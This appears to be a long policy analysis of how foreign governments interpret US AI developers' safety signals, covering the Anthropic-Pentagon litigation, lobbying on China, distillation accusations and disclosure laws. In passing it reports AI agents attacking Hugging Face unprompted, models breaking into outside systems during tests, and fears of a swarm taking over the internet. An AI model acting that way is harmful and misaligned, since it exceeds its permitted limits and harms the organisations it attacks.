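In 2026 the US government tried to undo Anthropic's limits on military use of its model Claude. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had begun using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes how contract talks broke down. Anthropic insisted on forbidding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that it must be free to put any technology it acquires to any lawful use, and that private vendors could not dictate how.

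Only the limit on weapons could do much to reassure a foreign government, whether in Beijing or Paris, because the limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Mondaq describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. He formally did so on March 3. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's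 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department also required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
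| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the statute require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | August 27, for Anthropic on four of five claims | September 25, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude would refuse necessary tasks |

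Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models running on national security systems. She also thought the government's conduct did not fit its stated fear. Officials had proposed treating the company as essential to national defence just before labelling it a threat, and they were still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with it.

The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms of use.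 By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this statute also requires malicious intent.

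Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

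### What a rival could learn from it

Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal. It put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the company gave the court evidence that cancellations could reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A careless developer would have had little reason to risk such losses over a clause about autonomous weapons.

But the same episode was bad news for a government worried about the American military. Suppose that government initially put the probability that Washington would restrain its own use of AI weapons at 0.5. Suppose also that such a dispute had a probability of 0.1 if Washington would show restraint and 0.3 if it would not. After the dispute, the government's estimate should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. The Pentagon's defenders could fairly object to these figures because the dispute was about who decides how the armed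 forces use a product. Officials can want to make that decision themselves and still decide against autonomous weapons. But a rival that already expects the worst is unlikely to interpret the dispute so generously.

The Pentagon could also turn to other developers. Patell and Guest note that it had made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose a foreign ministry thinks each of the four developers would refuse to supply autonomous weapons with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If the ministry becomes certain that Anthropic would refuse, this rises to 0.7³, or about 0.34. But if Anthropic's treatment also lowers the other three developers' probability of refusing to 0.5 each, the chance falls to about 0.13. A company could therefore leave its home state less constrained overall by proving its own restraint.

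Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which is some evidence against an effect that strong, although they did so only in their personal capacities. A refusal would also matter more if it came from a sole supplier. CNAS warns that a near-monopoly could weaken the US government's power to protect its security interests, and a foreign government might welcome a near-monopoly for the same reason.

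The litigation is mildly reassuring because an American developer refused its own military, survived, and persuaded one federal judge that the government had broken the law. No Chinese developer is known to have done anything similar. But the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, which suggests that this protection is limited. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. Courts are therefore most likely to defer to the military in wartime, when a rival would most want the company's limits to hold.

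The US government has also imposed its own limits. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that federal restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after a weeks-long dispute. A foreign government that sees an American company holding back a model therefore cannot assume the company chose to do so.

### How rivals see the link

Xiao (2025), quoted by Patell and Guest, is one of the few sources on how a rival state's specialists view foreign AI companies. Xiao studied how Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently connected DeepMind's capabilities to American state power, and Xiao concluded that they saw private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's. DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company was evidently enough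 for them to count its work as American.

These researchers do not set Chinese policy, and AlphaGo predates every safety framework, so the finding does not show how Beijing interprets a company's pledge. It also concerns capabilities, which a rival has good reason to treat differently from restraint. A state can buy or commandeer what its companies have built, so a breakthrough in a private laboratory makes the state more powerful. A company's caution does not transfer to the state in the same way, because officials who acquire a model need not keep the developer's rules.

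This makes a system card more alarming. In the earlier example of a model that could break into banks, the ministry read the card and put the chance that it faced a capable and unrestrained rival at 0.38. If the ministry is worried about the state and the gap is 0.1, its belief in the state's restraint rises only from 0.5 to 0.51. The chance is then 0.95 × 0.49, or about 0.47.

Patell and Guest add that American companies may have only limited links with the government while rivals believe the links are close. A company can do little to change that belief by publishing more, since a suspicious reader will expect close links to be kept secret.

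### September 2026

In September 2026 American developers and President Trump publicly disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Amodei called for slower development, Altman agreed, and OpenAI paused training of its latest models later that month. Trump answered that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

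President Trump stated American policy in his reply to the companies that month, which gave foreign governments far better evidence of what Washington would do than the companies' calls did. The calls were evidence of the companies' own views. But OpenAI did pause, and the government did not prevent it. A ministry estimating American capabilities over the next few months therefore had good reason to watch OpenAI, even though the pause was a poor guide to American policy.

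On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

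The president's signature makes the accord better evidence of state policy than the Seoul commitments. It shows that the administration prefers companies to police themselves and accepts outside auditors, but it does not make the companies' promises American obligations. Trump could bind the United States with a clear public undertaking to other governments, as the French president did in 1974, but he made this agreement with companies about how they would run themselves. The controls, auditors and board committees also do not limit what the armed forces do with a model.

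Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). If Clayton's office oversees the accord, foreign governments may well suspect that American intelligence will see the auditors' findings before anyone else.

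Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose remarks were reported by VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The understanding concerns much the same danger as Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, and it came from the two leaders who command the forces in question. But neither government included it in a written statement, and at a summit in Shenzhen that month Trump again opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. For Beijing, the president's oral assurance is a better guide to American policy than Anthropic's contract clause, which the Pentagon refused to accept, but the assurance is only talk until one of the governments gives something up to support it.

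## Company lobbying and rhetoric about rival countries

American AI developers publish safety documents, such as system cards, partly to show that they are careful. When they lobby their own government, several of the same developers argue that the United States must stay ahead of China and ask for policies that would hold China back. Much of this lobbying is public, so officials in both Beijing and Washington can read it alongside the safety documents.

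### Careful abroad, determined at home

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the US AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration was drafting. Lehane (2025), who signed the submission for OpenAI, opened it by quoting the president on sustaining and enhancing "America's global dominance". TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reports that the company described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". OpenAI also proposed banning Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, in what it called Tier 1 countries. In a statement the same day, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted the plan to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

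OpenAI issued a new version of its safety framework the following month, so a Chinese official could weigh one document against the other. In the earlier worked example, a system card raised a government's belief that a developer was restrained from 0.5 to 0.53. Suppose restrained developers also lobby in these terms with probability 0.5, and unrestrained ones with probability 0.8. After reading both the card and the lobbying, the official's belief should be

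(0.53 × 0.5) / (0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.8) = 0.265 / 0.641 ≈ 0.41,

which is lower than before the company published anything. A costly delay holds up better, since the same lobbying would reduce the belief from 0.86 only to 0.79. Lobbying does the most damage to cheap assurances, and most of what developers publish is cheap.

A company's safety disclosures and its lobbying may both be sincere. It can test its models scrupulously and still want its country to dominate, just as a navy with a perfect safety record can still threaten a neighboring country. A foreign official could therefore believe everything in the company's model card without feeling any safer, because the card is evidence about the risk of accidents, not about the aims expressed in the company's lobbying.

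### Who wants what from export controls

Anthropic has campaigned on China for longer than most developers. In a January Wall Street Journal article, Amodei (2025) called for strong export controls and predicted that AI would be able to complete tasks such as designing new weapons by 2027. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's chief executive thought he was building militarily important technology and wanted to keep it from China.

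Anthropic tightened its restrictions in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred customers anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by companies based in China or other places Anthropic does not serve. According to The Decoder's summary of the reasoning, authoritarian governments can legally compel such firms to share data and work with intelligence agencies. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported an executive's acknowledgement that the decision would reduce revenue, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, cited the ban straight after arguing that AI companies should "put America's national security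 first".

The ban was a good signal by the separating condition, since a company that cared only about revenue would have kept the customers. But it showed that Anthropic would lose money to keep its technology away from China. A costly signal meant for Washington is just as convincing in Beijing, where it is unwelcome. The ban probably did more to shape Chinese opinion of Anthropic than any system card could, because the sacrifice was so clear.

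Nvidia, which sells the chips, wants the opposite policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"* (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft as opponents of restrictions on open-weight models, and calls their opposition a direct counterweight to Amodei's position. Nvidia's position suits Beijing better but is hardly more reassuring, because any chip company would like a larger market. Beijing has also not treated access to the chips as a favour. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, but that Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry.

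Companies have used competition with China to argue both for and against restrictions on AI. OpenAI wanted bans in order to beat China, while Meta's submission to the Action Plan opposed controls on open-source models. As quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta called these models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and warned that controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Just Security found concern about China's progress in nearly every submission. Companies also have a financial interest in this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of this lobbying, mentions contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and a $249 million Defense Department deal for Scale in 2022.

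Chinese developers also talk about national competition. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, and that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. His remarks are milder than OpenAI's submission, since he did not ask his government to hold American companies back, though an American official might still take them as a declaration of rivalry. Chinese companies probably do most of their lobbying in private, so Washington should not infer from their few public statements that they want less.

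### A slowdown that depends on a lead

In January 2026, according to Semafor's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In May, Anthropic argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

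Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 12, gave more weight to caution. He argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

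- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the same essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to bar China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them. He also wanted tougher action against chip smugglers and against Chinese companies that use overseas data centres remotely. NDTV quotes him as wanting democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

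*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei acknowledges the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. If American developers were nine months ahead and wanted to stay at least six months ahead, they could spend three months on safety. If export controls stretched the lead to 24 months, they could spend 18, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. From Beijing's perspective, most of that time would come from China falling further behind, and any Chinese success would reduce it. The condition that Anthropic attached to its own pause in February has the same flaw.

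Amodei argues for a lead over parity. In an interview with Schneider for ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward. A country well ahead can stop and check. But a lead that is expected to widen over three to five years gives the other side a reason to act early, before it is too weak to bargain. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and the essay comes close to giving a timetable for it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make other sources of national strength irrelevant. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for never discussing the security dilemma.

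Amodei took the idea of pacing partly from *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed in July. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A foreign government could accept this more easily than Amodei's plan, because the signatories proposed working with other countries, whereas Amodei proposed a pact among democracies before any agreement with China (though he added that the steps need not go strictly in order). The letter is useful to a ministry as evidence that many people inside the laboratories are worried, but it does not commit any laboratory to slow down, because the employees do not run their companies.

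### From a breach of terms to a state accusation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer may legitimately use its best model to train a cheaper one of its own, but American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission. Anthropic cited distillation as one reason for the September 2025 ban, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission.

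The US government gradually took up the complaint. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) recounts that a White House memo in April 2026 called industrial-scale Chinese distillation "adversarial". The administration later threatened sanctions. In an open letter of July 27, Amodei tied the issue to export controls. The Brazilian report *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) quotes his argument that distillation lets China build much better models than its chip supply would normally allow, and so partly get around the chip bans.

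On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities and hidden reasoning from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies alleged that the companies had done this since at least late 2024, using networks of fraudulent accounts, bulk queries and specially written prompts.

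The agencies' accusation went beyond a breach of terms of use, which a developer can establish from its own records. According to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026), the agencies added that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation improved military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies. This turned a commercial dispute partly into an accusation against the Chinese state, although awareness falls well short of the direction or control that would make the state legally responsible.

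The agencies' support should add more to the companies' claims if the agencies had evidence of their own. If they mostly relied on what the developers gave them, a third government that treated the advisory as separate confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice. The claim about Beijing's awareness is the most likely to rest on intelligence and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic has separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the advisory measures how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation.

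China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. It also described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. These defences are in tension, because a company that had distilled nothing would not need to argue that the practice is common. The Foreign Ministry simply attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

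The accusation weakens reassurance in both directions. Four of the six companies had signed the Chinese industry commitments on safety, and two had signed the Seoul commitments. An American official who believes the companies set up fraudulent accounts will presumably trust those commitments less. The agencies also advised American developers to verify identities more strictly and to move suspected attackers to weaker models, though they conceded that this could affect legitimate users. A Chinese researcher who sends a model thousands of queries to check the claims in its system card might look much like a distiller.

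### What Beijing made of it

Amodei's essay appeared four days after the advisory, and Chinese officials and state media treated the two as connected. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety.

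Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry treated Amodei's essay almost as White House policy and called it further proof of American "technological hegemony". But on September 9, three days before the essay came out, Chen and Li reported nearly the same words as the ministry's response to the advisory. The quotation is therefore poor evidence that the ministry confuses Anthropic with the US government.

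The scholars the Global Times consulted for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* mostly looked for a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models that compete on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought that technology companies gain from making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a company that appears to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure" with a higher valuation. In April, Chinese commentators had mostly accepted Anthropic's claims about Mythos. If Liu's view spreads, Chinese readers may start to discount American warnings about capability as well as American promises of restraint.

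Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, by contrast, evidently takes American disclosures about dangerous capabilities seriously. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, he cited technologies from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking tasks. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. KPBS's account of his essay does not mention the companies' safeguards.

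### Whether the rhetoric matters

Governments may have reason to discount this lobbying and rhetoric. Politicians and companies everywhere talk tough for domestic audiences, and a message that nearly every developer sends is weak evidence about any one of them. If restrained and unrestrained developers were equally likely to lobby against China, the official in the worked example should return to an estimate of 0.53. China Daily, another state newspaper, called the essay and the industry's support for it "a coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, but also urged the two countries to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Washington and Beijing also kept talking, and later that month they agreed to set up the incident channel. State media write for a domestic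 audience too, so their anger may not reflect what Chinese officials think in private.

Beijing can dismiss a company's talk of winning but not its lobbying, because Chinese laboratories will have fewer chips if Washington adopts the restrictions Anthropic asks for. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by KPBS, said the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted its access to computing power. A developer that wants China's trust while lobbying for those restrictions has no good answer to that question.

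The more hopeful view is that a call for restraint is most believable from a hawk. Amodei has a hawkish record, and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". Someone who badly wants the United States to win would not normally ask it to slow down, so Amodei is probably worried. His call for restraint also hurt him politically. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked him from the opposite side to the Global Times, and Trump called such proposals part of a "SICK conspiracy".

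It is less clear whether the call went against Anthropic's interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with a claimed market of $30 trillion. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, especially if it also restricts the company's cheapest competitors. Amodei himself described coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because the company made it without waiting for anyone else.

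Amodei's record as a hawk on China makes him more believable when he warns about the danger of AI, but less believable when he speaks about American intentions. A Chinese official who trusted him completely would conclude that frontier models might soon escape control, and that one of the leading American developers wanted China kept as far behind as possible. The official might then favour talks on preventing accidents, but would also have good reason to speed up China's chip programme.

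## Voluntary disclosure compared with disclosure required by law

Developers choose what to say in essays and lobbying submissions, and until recently they had almost as much choice over what went in a system card. Since January 2026, Californian law has required the largest developers to publish much of what they used to disclose voluntarily. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that mislead it. A foreign government reading a company document now has to consider whether lying or leaving something out would have broken a law.

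### What a legal duty changes

California's law, Senate Bill 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement.

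The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The law should change what a foreign government infers from a card. In the earlier worked example, the government's belief that a developer was restrained rose from 0.50 to 0.53 when the developer published a card. If restrained and unrestrained developers both publish because they have to, the belief stays at 0.50.

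The contents of the card, however, become more believable. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer then declares it safe. If developers declare safe models safe with probability 0.95 and dangerous models safe with probability 0.5, the chance of danger falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.665), or about 18%. If fear of punishment reduces the second probability to 0.2, the chance of danger falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.665), or about 8%.

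A developer can still show something about its character by disclosing more than the law requires, but outsiders need to know what the law requires to recognize this. Anthropic probably had to publish some kind of report on Mythos Preview, although its card looked voluntary because the model was not on general sale. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model, and Anthropic's partners were using Mythos to repair their own software. The card was 244 pages long, which is more than the law required.

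The effect of a legal penalty depends on its size. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the earlier pledge example, a company could gain $100 million by breaking its word and would lose $300 million if exposed, so the pledge restrained it only if the chance of exposure was above 33.3%. Adding a $1 million fine lowers this threshold to 33.2%. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine of $1.5 billion would lower the threshold to about 5.6%.

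California's law may have more effect by making exposure more likely. Developers must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. They also may not punish employees responsible for assessing risk if those employees report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. This protection does not cover employees who warn a foreign government.

Legal duties have done less to make disclosures comparable. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Two companies can therefore both comply while using thresholds that a foreign ministry cannot compare.

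The law also leaves companies fairly free to withdraw their promises. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have been fined for ignoring its pledge to pause, but not for dropping it, which it did less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

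### What California can keep back

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, but foreign governments cannot demand the unredacted versions.

The rules on internal use limit public access even further. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Reports of serious incidents are also exempt, although officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, using only anonymised and aggregated information. The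 Chinese government may therefore learn that companies have lost control of models without learning which companies or models were involved, although the US government can receive those details.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer need not assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model. If the law strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, the contract prevails. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a foreign government that discovers a company has lied must rely on the attorney general to act.

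New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows the Californian model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Foreign ministries benefit less from these differences than New York does, because they will mostly read the same documents as before.

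| Regime | What developers provide | Who receives it | What the public can read | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, risk assessments, serious incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions | No compulsory outside audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The public and a new state office | Much the same | No compulsory outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
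| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical documentation, risk assessments, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Summaries of training data and some safety summaries | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI measures | Security assessments and details of training data and algorithms | Chinese regulators | Names of registered services | Regulators | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service |
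| US Executive Order 14409 | Early access to models | Federal agencies | Nothing routinely | Federal agencies, in secret | None, because it is voluntary |
| OECD reporting framework | Answers to a standard questionnaire | The OECD | All the answers | Nobody | None, because it is voluntary |

### The EU as a receiving government

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. American developers in that market must therefore give information directly to a foreign authority, the European Commission's AI Office. Other foreign governments mostly depend on what a company publishes or what its home state passes on.

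The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this category. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of systemic risks, as quoted by Fortune (2026), includes cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. However, the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission can ask about the dangers of an American model but not about the Pentagon's use of it.

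In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety requires developers of the riskiest models to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to manage the risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No major Chinese developer is on the list.

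Signing the code was not much of a sacrifice, since the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, which even a careless developer would want. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act, so it has to prove compliance another way, and Brussels will not necessarily learn less about its models. The code differs from the Seoul commitments mainly because it is backed by law. Mistral, for instance, never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but if one of its models poses systemic risk, it must now tell the AI Office how it manages that risk.

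The Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2, 2026, so in May it still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on Mythos. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by IAPP, said that once its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

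According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can use its new powers to request documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, but the press was already reporting the requests on August 26. One set covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, placed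 the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission would not name the recipients or their countries. Other governments therefore cannot tell whether DeepSeek or Zhipu received a request.

It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq writes that a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring one. But Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, reports that the AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information". In a parallel procedure for AI systems, companies may decline to answer a simple request. In both procedures, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, which makes the replies more believable than a system card.

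The companies replied, but the Commission wanted more information. By mid-October it had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of its information requests. Both had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If this second-hand account is right, it is the clearest case so far in which a government receiving voluntary disclosures had an alternative and chose to use it.

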